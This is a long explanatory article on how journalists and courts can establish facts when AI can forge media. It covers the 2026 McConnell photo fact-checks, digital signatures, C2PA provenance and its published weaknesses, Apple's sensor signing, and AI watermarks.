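# Authenticating Files or Corroborating Claims: Establishing Facts When AI Can Forge Evidence

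## What authentication and corroboration each establish

Artificial intelligence can now produce convincing photographs, video, speech, documents and whole websites depicting things that never existed. Reporters, courts and fact-checkers who must establish a fact from such material can authenticate the file or corroborate the claim. Authentication establishes that a file is what someone says it is, such as an unaltered photograph from a given camera. Corroboration supports a claim with further sources whose errors do not depend on those of the first source. Two pictures of an American senator, which circulated within a week of each other in July 2026, show how much authentication and corroboration can differ.

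### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

US Senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital on 14 June 2026 after a fall at home, and for weeks he disclosed little about his condition. On 7 July an X account posted a picture that appeared to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, checked it for the fact-checking site Lead Stories with OpenAI's public tool, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI also embeds in its images. Payne also noted visible faults, such as tubes that merged into one another and machines with illogical shapes. Snopes found the same watermark, which had survived screenshots on Reddit and X, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

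On 12 July McConnell's office released a statement about the fall and a photograph of him sitting propped on pillows in a rehabilitation centre, with a newspaper in his hand and his wife, Elaine Chao, beside him. The same day, people on X claimed that the photograph was AI-generated or came from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, consulted two forensics specialists for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analysed the pixels, and Hany Farid's team at GetReal Security examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI generation, and OpenAI's and Google's checking tools detected no markers. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that some tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability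 of it, but none could definitively prove the picture genuine.

The tools did better on the fake because finding a watermark is strong evidence that an image came from a generator that uses it. The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence that an image is real, since generators outside the SynthID programme do not add that watermark. A forensic test that finds nothing likewise rules out only the traces it was built to detect.

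The best evidence for the rehabilitation photograph came from outside it. Payne (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available*, pointed out that the newspaper in the photograph matched the Washington Post's sports page for 12 July. No photograph from 2023 could contain that page. Payne also ran a reverse image search, which returned dozens of copies from 12 July or later and one result dated 2023. That result led to an unrelated Instagram post from 2022 that did not include the photograph. None of this is conclusive. A newspaper shows only the earliest date a photograph could have been taken, and only if nobody pasted it in. Stamm told PolitiFact that there is no ironclad way to date a photograph once someone has sent it online, and advised doubters to look for other photographs. At that point the senator's office was the only source of this one.

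People arguing over these pictures ran together three questions:

- **Is the file genuine?** Did a camera record it, and has anyone altered it since?
- **Does it show what the caption says?** Is this the right person, in the right place, on the right day?
- **Is the claim true?** Was McConnell dying, or was he recovering?

The watermark on the life-support picture showed that the file was not a photograph. The caption was false too, because a generated image records no actual moment. But the watermark was not evidence about McConnell's health, since a forger can also invent a picture of a man who really is on life support. For evidence about his health, Payne had only a search of news sites, which turned up no credible report.

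The theory that the rehabilitation photograph was taken in 2023 challenged only its caption, since a genuine photograph can be three years old. A picture of the senator in a hospital room, posted on 18 July, raised a similar question about who had released it. The person who posted it attributed it to McConnell's team and listed its oddities, such as two different room numbers at the same door. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, checked the attribution without forensic tools. He searched the senator's website and social media accounts, telephoned the office, and found no evidence that the staff had released the picture. Whether AI had made it remained unresolved, but the attribution could be checked without settling that.

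McConnell returned to the Senate in person on 14 September and described himself as "still not quite back to 100%", according to WPXI's *McConnell returns to the Senate for the first time* (2026). His appearance established that he had survived and was well enough to attend. It did not strengthen the forensic case that the July photograph was authentic, and it is weak evidence of how ill he had been when the rumours began.

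### Authentication, verification and transparency

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms for establishing facts. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published the report in July 2026, drawing on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists. The report defines authentication as confirming that a piece of information is real, and compares it to Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it claims. It stresses that authenticating a document does not establish that its contents are true. For example, a photograph of a missile fragment can be real whether or not the missile came from the country named in the caption.

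Verification, in this scheme, means triangulating information to confirm the facts. A reporter telephones experts and eyewitnesses and compares documents and digital traces. Corroboration is the core of this work, but the sources must not share errors.

Transparency means showing the audience how someone produced a piece of information and what interests drove the work. Schellmann and colleagues mention sidebars on how a newsroom reported a story and links to the raw documents. Transparency lets outsiders repeat the checks on a claim, but it is not itself a check. Payne's Lead Stories articles on McConnell link to archived copies of the posts and searches, so readers can check the misleading 2023 search result themselves.

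Authentication establishes something about a file, while corroboration supports a claim with several lines of evidence. The two can overlap because the claim may itself be about a file. Payne, for example, defended the date of a photograph using the Washington Post page, which was outside evidence of the kind a reporter gathers for verification. Authentication and corroboration therefore can't be neatly separated by whether the work is done with technical tools or by people.

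The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes an open standard for signed records of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it changed. The group warns in its public explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true or accurate.

### Accepting a fake and rejecting something true

Anyone who judges evidence can go wrong by accepting a fake, as people did when they took the life-support picture for a photograph, or by rejecting something true, as others did when they dismissed the rehabilitation photograph.

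An X user claimed that AI had made the whole of a photograph showing McConnell with a newspaper in his hand, and as proof posted what looked like a sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled lettering. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the version that a reporter had posted, which measured only 713 by 660 pixels, and got a blur with no legible text. AI "enhancement" had invented the lettering and turned the Texas A&M logo on a baseball player's helmet into something like a New York Yankees logo. People who accepted the fake close-up therefore rejected a photograph that all the other evidence supported.

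A stricter test for pictures tends to keep out more fakes but also reject more real ones. If editors had accepted only pictures that a forensic tool could prove genuine, they would have rejected both the life-support fake and the real rehabilitation photograph. If they had accepted every picture in which the tools found no trace of AI, they would have published the real photograph, but also any fake the tools missed. How strict to be depends on whether accepting a fake or rejecting a real picture does more harm, and a newspaper on deadline may judge that differently from a criminal court.

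Rejecting something true can also be the aim: the liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

### A bridge at 14:00: hashes and signatures

Suppose someone posts a video online and says it shows a bridge being struck at 14:00 that day. Suppose also that the phone that recorded the video digitally signed it.

A digital signature depends on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file into a short string of bits called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is always 256 bits long, whether the input is one word or an hour of film. The same file always yields the same digest. According to NIST, the US standards agency, any change to the input will very probably change the digest, and finding two different inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. A digest can therefore identify a file, much as a fingerprint identifies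 a person, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.

A digest alone does not show who computed it. For that the signer needs a pair of mathematically related numbers, or keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure, which for the bridge video would run as follows:

1. The phone computes the digest of the video.
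2. The phone feeds the digest and its private key into a signing algorithm. The output is the signature, a string of bits that travels with the video.
3. A viewer's software computes the digest of the video it has received. It then runs a verification algorithm on that digest, the signature and the phone's public key, and the algorithm accepts or rejects.

If someone has replaced even a single frame, the digest in the last step no longer matches the signature and the check fails. C2PA likens a file and its signed record to two puzzle pieces that stop fitting together if either changes shape. Checking a signature doesn't require the private key, but making one that passes does.

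According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it from the phone can sign a forgery that passes. A failed check shows that the bits differ from the ones the phone signed, but it doesn't prove forgery, because a messaging app also changes the bits when it compresses the video.

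### What other sources could add

Now suppose that three other sources turn up: a second witness, a satellite image and a traffic sensor on the bridge. How much they add depends on whether they are independent. Two sources are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, one source's report carries no information about the other's. Write A for "the witness reports a strike" and B for "the sensor shows traffic stopping". Independence then means

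P(A and B | struck) = P(A | struck) × P(B | struck),

and that the same equation holds with "not struck" in place of "struck".

The condition "for someone who already knows" matters because good sources often agree by responding to the same event, and such agreement is no sign of dependence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources would also agree in error. If the bridge is intact, and the witness reports a strike only because she saw the video on her phone, both are wrong and her report adds almost nothing. Something similar may have happened with the McConnell photograph. McCullough found users on X citing answers from Grok, X's chatbot, and what purported to be Google's AI search, all dating the picture to 2023. None of these posts linked to a dated original. Grok's answer repeated a claim already in circulation, so it hardly counted as a second source.

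Each kind of evidence about the bridge could settle something different:

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature on the video | The holder of the phone's private key signed this exact file, and nobody has changed it since. If the signed record includes a time and place, those are the ones the phone recorded. | Whether the phone's clock was right, and whether the lens faced the bridge or a screen |
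| Second witness | A person nearby saw or heard a strike, at roughly what time, and what happened before and after | The exact minute, and whether the witness was really there or had already seen the video |
| Satellite image | The bridge was standing on one pass and lay broken on the next | The minute and the cause, and whether the video is genuine |
| Traffic sensor | Vehicles stopped crossing at a particular minute | Why they stopped: a strike, a police closure or a power cut |

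Suppose that satellite images show the bridge whole at 11:00 and broken at 16:00, and that the sensor counts its last vehicle at 13:59. Together, these records make a strike at about 14:00 quite likely, even if the video is a forgery made afterwards to illustrate a real event. A valid signature could establish that the video is an unaltered recording from a particular phone, even if no witness, satellite or sensor had covered the bridge, but the recording might still show a different bridge.

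The other sources also reach an investigator as files, web pages and phone calls, which forgers can fake. Schellmann and colleagues ask how a reporter can be confident that the person on a video call is who they say they are, or that a website belongs to the organisation named on it, when AI can generate a working site with a plausible history at minimal cost. They write that establishing one fact increasingly means establishing the facts it depends on. The investigator at the bridge would want to know who runs the sensor and whether anyone could have edited its log, and a signature on the log would help them find out.

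## Signed capture and C2PA, from the camera to the viewer

A valid signature does not show who holds the private key or why anyone should trust them. The C2PA standard adds rules about who gets a trusted key, what the signer states about the file, and how a viewer's software checks it. Suppose a passer-by photographs the broken bridge with a Google Pixel 10 and sends the picture to a newspaper, which crops and publishes it. The phone's camera app attaches a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph. Google describes the design in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025).

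### From the shutter to the label

The phone creates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a security chip built to stop anyone extracting them. Google then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine copy of the camera app. Google's servers first check evidence generated by the phone's hardware, a process called attestation. This evidence shows that the phone is a real device that started up with an approved version of Android, and that the chip created the key itself. It also shows which app requested the key and how recently the phone received security updates. C2PA's certification programme gave the app Assurance Level 2, its highest rating. The phone uses each key for only one photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys.

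When the passer-by presses the shutter, the app computes a digest of the image and puts it in a manifest, the signed C2PA record attached to the file. A manifest contains assertions, which are statements such as "captured with a camera", and a claim, which lists the assertions with a digest of each. The chip signs the claim. If someone later rewrites an assertion, its digest no longer matches the one in the claim. The manifest normally sits inside the image file, and a digest cannot cover the record that contains it. C2PA therefore allows an exclusion range, a part of the file that the digest leaves out.

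The amount of information in a manifest depends on the device. Samples from a Leica camera published in *C2PA Investigations* (Bray, 2025) include the camera body's serial number and individual adjustments made in Adobe's editing software. The record from a Pixel 10 identified the device only as a Pixel camera.

Certificates expire, so anyone who checks the picture years later needs to know that the phone signed it while its certificate was valid. A trusted timestamp provides evidence of this. Usually a device sends a digest of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an online service that adds the current time and signs the two together. The Pixel 10 can produce the timestamp itself, using a clock in a protected part of the processor, separate from the one the user can set. This clock synchronises whenever the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off.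 The phone could therefore timestamp the bridge photograph even if the strike had knocked out the mobile network.

The newspaper now crops the picture in Photoshop. Goedecke explains in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that Photoshop keeps the camera's record and adds another, signed with a key that Adobe has certified. Cropping changes the file's digest, so the camera's signature no longer covers the image that readers see. They have to trust Photoshop's record that the crop came from the phone's original.

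Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a manifest, so a validator, the software that checks manifests, also checks who certified the key. The phone's certificate leads back through a chain of certificates to one on the C2PA trust list, which held only 26 certificates when Goedecke looked in mid-2026. Goedecke also tested a forgery by Neal Krawetz, a prominent critic of C2PA, and the validator reported that the signature had an untrusted root. Goedecke thinks Krawetz's warning was right when he made it, before C2PA launched the list in mid-2025.

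For the picture as it left the phone, a validator works through these steps:

1. It checks the file's digest, leaving out the exclusion range, and the signature on the claim.
2. It follows the chain of certificates to the trust list.
3. It uses the timestamp to check that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

The standard leaves one more check optional: whether the issuer has since revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

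The reader sees only a short label. In September 2026, Google Messages added a panel headed "How this was made", which users find by pressing and holding a picture and tapping "Info". Sood (2026) notes in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the panel shows the history attached to a file, not whether the picture is real or fake. Google wants people to distinguish media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. Lynch and Hanna argue against labelling only AI content, citing research that people then wrongly assume unlabelled content is free of AI.

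### What a valid result proves

A valid result for the passer-by's original file proves that someone signed it with a key certified for the Pixel Camera app, and that nobody has since changed it outside the exclusion range. A legitimate signer can still sign a misleading statement, which is why *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a "declarative" system.

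"Captured with a camera" is an assertion. A reader who concludes from it that the phone photographed a broken bridge is assuming that the scene in front of the lens was real, that the camera signed only what its own sensor recorded, and that nobody had taken control of the phone. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the cryptography works correctly.

### Screens, a Nikon camera and compromised phones

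A forger can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake scene. The resulting photograph will have a valid key, digest, signature and timestamp, and the assertion that a camera captured it will be true. Goedecke supposes that the forger would have to take care to make such a picture look real. Sony's cameras have a countermeasure called 3D verification, which, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, can confirm that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video.

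At the beginning of September 2025, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, found that the Nikon Z6 III could sign a picture its sensor had not recorded. Nikon had just added C2PA signing to the camera in a firmware update. The camera's multiple-exposure mode accepted a picture from another camera as one of its frames and signed the combination. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* shows the result, a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" that passed the online check as a genuine Z6 III photograph. The signing camera had its lens cap on and contributed only a black frame. With more effort, Horshack also got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

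Horshack had exploited the signing of multiple exposures, without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. Nikon could close the loophole with an update that stopped cameras from signing such images, but it also had to deal with cameras whose owners never installed the update. It told PetaPixel that it was investigating, then suspended the authentication service. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains why that was not enough. Cameras already set up for signing kept signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service, and validators kept accepting their pictures because they did not check for revocation.

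A phone adds a large operating system between the sensor and the signing key. In August 2026, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, used an attacker's control of that system to produce an AI-generated image that C2PA validation identified as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app, and a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera". Google apparently removed the video's label the same day, but Buchanan replaced it with another.

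An attacker with full control of the phone's operating system does not need to extract the private key from the security chip, because the chip will sign whatever data the attacker supplies. Attestation does not reliably reveal the takeover, because it covers the state in which the phone started and its software version, and exploiting a flaw in the running system changes neither. Google's servers therefore continue to issue certificates to the compromised phone.

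When Buchanan published, anyone could download software that took over fully updated Pixel phones. Google can patch such flaws, but Buchanan argues that AI is helping people find them faster than Google fixes them. The first forgeries used a hardware attack instead, and Buchanan judges that most phones already sold have no realistic defence against it. Governments and phone-forensics companies, which the public would particularly want to keep from forging evidence, also stockpile unpublished exploits. Buchanan tested the software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a, which are older than the Pixel 10, but the weakness is in what Android's attestation can detect and isn't specific to one model.

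Casual forgery is harder than this may suggest. A reporter for Android Authority failed in several basic attempts to fake the Pixel 10's credentials, though removing them was easy.

### The Maryland and NSA analysis

Even if every camera signed only what it should, the rest of the system could still mislead a viewer. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Krawetz is the critic whose forgery Goedecke tested.

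They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, under which C2PA certifies products. For part of the work they used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and using software to work out what could happen when an attacker interfered with it. C2PA failed all five of the security goals they tested, two that it claims to meet and three more that they consider essential for any such system.

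| Security goal | What it requires | How C2PA fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity (claimed) | Validators detect tampering with the credentials | Validators may accept a manifest signed with a key known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity (claimed) | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | An attacker with a compromised key can sign an altered file afresh |
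| Timestamp agreement (added) | Camera and validator agree on the time | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validator consistency (added) | Validators using the same rules and trust lists agree about a file | Certified validators contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity (added) | Validators detect any change to the file | An attacker can change the exclusion range unnoticed |

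The exclusion range has to include the manifest, but C2PA also lets device makers put other data there so that users can remove it later for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in this range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. In the bridge example, someone could give a genuine photograph of a different broken bridge the right coordinates, and it would still pass.

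The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp with another. A person who wanted to discredit the bridge photograph could make it appear that the phone had signed it a day after the strike. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting evidence of the time inside the signed data.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. A validator that does check may use only a live query, which can reveal to the issuer which certificate someone is looking at. Every Pixel photograph has its own certificate, so revealing the certificate amounts to revealing the photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that validators instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA forbids this. The Nikon case shows the drawback of C2PA's approach. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate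 in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature on an AI image as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

Validators can also reject a genuine file. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered it. Signed files can become unverifiable within months, partly because certificates expire, but US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

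Certification does not catch these faults. It relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, does not examine source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions, though they do not say which in their summary. Version 2.4, published that April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

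They had no complaint about the underlying cryptography, which they called "battle tested". On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms in their joint statement, so readers cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in cameras and phones. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes built on different mathematics.

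Photographs are more exposed to such discoveries than most internet traffic, because people may want to check them decades later. If someone learned to forge signatures under an old scheme, a validator could no longer distinguish a photograph signed in 2026 from a forgery made afterwards with a 2026 date. A timestamp would help only if its own signature were still secure.

### Lost manifests and exposed photographers

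Readers can't use a C2PA manifest, even a valid one, unless it reaches them. Schellmann and colleagues describe how one unnamed news organisation tried to preserve manifests from camera to publication. At first, the software that imported photographs stripped the manifests, and the newsroom had to persuade the supplier to fix it. When the archive moved to a new cloud system, staff suspected another loss, but this was a false alarm. By July 2026 the manifests survived inside the organisation, but the publishing system still did not support them and removed them before readers saw the pictures, so readers would have to trust the newsroom's account of the chain of custody.

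Social media platforms cause the same loss on a much larger scale. Goedecke notes that a picture sent through Facebook's messaging loses its manifest. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, viewers on Instagram or X in April 2026 saw no verifiable provenance even if the photographer had signed the picture. Keeping manifests costs money because each adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file. Some watermarks can help recover a lost manifest. Schellmann and colleagues point out that social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to preserve the metadata that verification experts want.

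Signed pictures are therefore rare. FotoForensics, an image-analysis site, receives about a dozen a week, according to Goedecke, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 images it processes in a year. Nearly all of the signed pictures are AI-generated, because AI companies sign their output and most cameras do not. One site's uploads are not a fair sample of the internet, but they illustrate why a missing manifest is weak evidence of forgery. A forger can remove the manifest that identifies a picture as AI-generated, which leaves the picture unsigned, like most genuine photographs.

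Some photographers have good reason to remove the record themselves. The newsroom in the trial worried that a full manifest could reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source, and that an authoritarian government could use manifests to track journalists. A camera's serial number, like the one in Bray's Leica sample, would link a picture published under a reporter's name to one published anonymously. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* observes that C2PA's designers meant any compatible system to be able to read and exchange such data, so collecting it would not be difficult.

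The Pixel 10's single-use certificates prevent pictures from being linked to each other, but a location stored in the file can still put people in danger. News organisations sometimes deliberately give photographers devices without C2PA when sending them into hostile places. Their pictures then appear as unverified alongside signed ones, so viewers may trust these photographers least, even though they took the greatest risks.

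### The case for a publisher's signature

Defenders of C2PA reply that critics expect the wrong thing from it, and that the most useful signature comes from a publisher. A broadcaster would check the bridge photograph by its usual methods and then sign it with its own key, so viewers would know that the broadcaster stood behind it. An attacker who compromised the phone could not forge that signature. The broadcaster could also sign a picture from a camera without C2PA, and could leave out details that endanger the photographer.

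This seems the most defensible use of the standard, although the signature is only as reliable as the publisher's checking. The signature adds little on the broadcaster's own website, where the secure connection already shows viewers whose site they are on. It would add more when other people repost the picture, if the platform keeps the manifest. Schellmann and colleagues wonder whether a well-known national newsroom might weaken its own name by adding a second credential beside it, but they think a local outlet covering national or international news could gain trust if its audience understood the standard.

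Goedecke also defends camera signatures. Most people who want to pass off an AI picture will not compromise a phone, so C2PA could stop much ordinary fakery in the long run, once every camera signs its pictures and every platform keeps the record. But one skilled person could sign forgeries for thousands of customers. And if the label is nearly always right, people will learn to believe it, which makes the rare forgery more valuable to someone trying to influence an election or a trial. Goedecke accepts part of this objection and advises scepticism about unlikely pictures even when their metadata is in order.

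### Signing inside the sensor

The Nikon and Pixel forgeries both exploited the gap between capturing an image and signing it. Researchers at ETH Zurich have proposed closing that gap by signing images, video or sound within the sensor chip at the moment of capture, as described in PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). An attacker who took over the rest of the device could not then substitute another picture before the signing.

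Apple released a similar system in September 2026 called Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching provenance only after capture, which leaves time for someone to replace the pixels, and for depending on every program in the editing chain. Reference Image works in two stages. In the first, the phone restarts the sensor in a mode that prevents the sensor's software from altering the image, and the sensor immediately signs the raw pixels to produce a "digital negative".

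The negative also includes two limits on the time of capture. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and the latest one shows that the photograph is no older than the token. The token serves the same purpose as the newspaper in McConnell's hand, but it can't be pasted in. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time. A photograph of the bridge might carry the limits 13:52 and 14:06. This range is less precise than a single clock reading, but it does not depend on the phone's clock.

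If the photographer decides to use the picture, the second stage takes place on Apple's servers. They check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign that image for Apple. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can inspect the server software. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the public cannot tell which phone took it or whether two pictures came from the same phone. Apple can still revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor.

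Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable method yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Gregory has worked on trusted camera apps for human rights groups for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. The design protects against Buchanan's attack in principle, because an attacker who controls the operating system cannot change what the sensor has already signed. It also makes everyone depend on Apple, which certifies the sensors, runs the servers and decides what to revoke. Apple uses a private AI model to look for sensor data that its hardware should not produce. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from assessing that part of the system.

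InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers discussing the design online soon raised the old problem of photographing a screen. Buchanan had predicted before the launch that Apple's control over its hardware might push forgers towards this method. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the fraud model checks for it. If the model failed to detect a convincing picture of a bridge on a screen, Apple would sign the photograph, and the two time limits would correctly show when someone had photographed the screen.

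## Watermarks, detectors and layered checks

A C2PA manifest is metadata stored separately from a picture's pixels, so a platform can remove it without changing them. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, whether in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the choice of words in a text. AI companies add it when their systems generate the content. A detector programmed with the secret pattern can then find the watermark in a copy that has lost all its metadata.

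### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", normally by using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead uses a secret key combined with the few preceding words. The key might select "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, so neither word becomes more common and readers don't notice the watermark. The text matches the key's selections more often than it would by chance, and anyone who has the key can test for that.

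Suppose a passage contains 100 places where two words were equally likely, and the key selects one of the two at each place. Text written without the key will match its selections about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If someone edits a watermarked passage and 70 matches remain, that is still strong evidence of the watermark, because chance produces 70 or more in only about one unmarked passage in 25,000. If the passage had only 10 such places, chance would produce the same proportion, 7 or more matches, about one time in six.

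Short texts are therefore hard to test for a watermark. Factual statements and computer code are also hard to test because they leave the model few free choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark key cannot affect the choice.

A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Translations carry the watermark too, because Claude chooses every word. If a witness to the bridge strike gave a statement in another language and a reporter had Claude translate it, the translation would test as AI text even though the whole account came from the witness.

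### Watermarks in images

Images have more room than text for a hidden signal. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that digital pictures contain a lot of noise that people can't see, whereas readers can notice almost any change to a sentence. Google's SynthID for images uses a trained neural network to make faint changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and its detector looks for the pattern.

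*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* gives figures for Pixel Seal, a watermark of the same general type from Meta, which hides 256 bits in each image. On 500 images without the watermark, the detector got an average of 50.2% of the bits right, about what guessing would achieve. On the same images with the watermark, it got 99.9% right. The researchers counted an image as watermarked if the detector got at least 75% of the bits right, and no watermarked image fell below 90% after cropping or a simulated screenshot.

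SynthID spread beyond Google in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that its images would carry SynthID as well as C2PA manifests. The company added the watermark to audio in July and extended its marking to text in the EU in October. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reports that Google's tools had produced more than 100 billion images and videos by the spring. A French account of that article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression, but notes that platforms' systems do not work well together.

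Meta, for example, uses a watermark called Content Seal instead of SynthID. The European Broadcasting Union's guide to detection tools (EBU) notes that Reuters tested Meta's public detector in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Laboratory results for one watermark therefore don't reliably predict how well a public detector for another will work.

As with the McConnell photographs, a detected watermark suggests AI origin, but a missing one proves nothing. Someone may have removed it, and many generators never add one. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators it examined. OpenAI's checking tool therefore gives no conclusion when it finds neither a watermark nor a manifest.

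Even a positive result is only as reliable as the tool that reports it. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture that made an arrested activist appear to be crying. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini three times to check it for SynthID, Google's watermark. Gemini's first answer was that the picture carried the watermark, its second was that the picture was authentic, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini appeared to repeat its result for the first file in a conversation whenever someone uploaded another. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

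### What EU law requires

Companies are adding watermarks partly because the law now requires some form of marking. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output machine-readable as marked content and detectable as artificial, as far as is technically feasible. United Nations University notes that the requirement covers text, images, audio and video. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

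A Code of Practice, which about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, had joined by July, sets out how to comply. PPC Land, a trade site for online advertising, reports that the code calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and that signatories' detection systems must work together by 2 February 2027. Models launched before August 2026 have a transition period. Anthropic is applying its text watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

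Article 50 also requires people who publish AI content to disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, AI-generated text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty for text generally applies only to published material that informs the public about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that meets both conditions could therefore lawfully print an AI-drafted article without a label, though a reader with the right detector could still find the watermark.

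None of this binds a forger who runs an open-source model at home and leaves the watermark out.

### Can anyone build a watermark that stays?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions nobody can build a "strong" watermark, one that an attacker cannot remove without noticeably damaging the content. They made two assumptions about the attacker:

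- The attacker can judge whether a piece of content is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve this quality, and a reasonable number of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The attacker makes random changes one at a time and keeps only those that leave the response good. Eventually the result is close to a random pick from all the good responses. A useful detector must rarely flag content that the watermarked model did not produce, so only a small share of those responses can carry the watermark, and the attacker's version will almost certainly test as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

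For ordinary prose, both assumptions now hold well enough to matter in practice. Anyone can download a capable language model that adds no watermark, then use it to reword a text and judge the result. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, expects moderate to heavy rewording to remove Claude's watermark, though the writing may suffer. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation greatly reduces its text detector's confidence score. The second assumption is weakest for exact code and short factual answers, which have few good alternatives, but they are also hard to watermark for the same reason.

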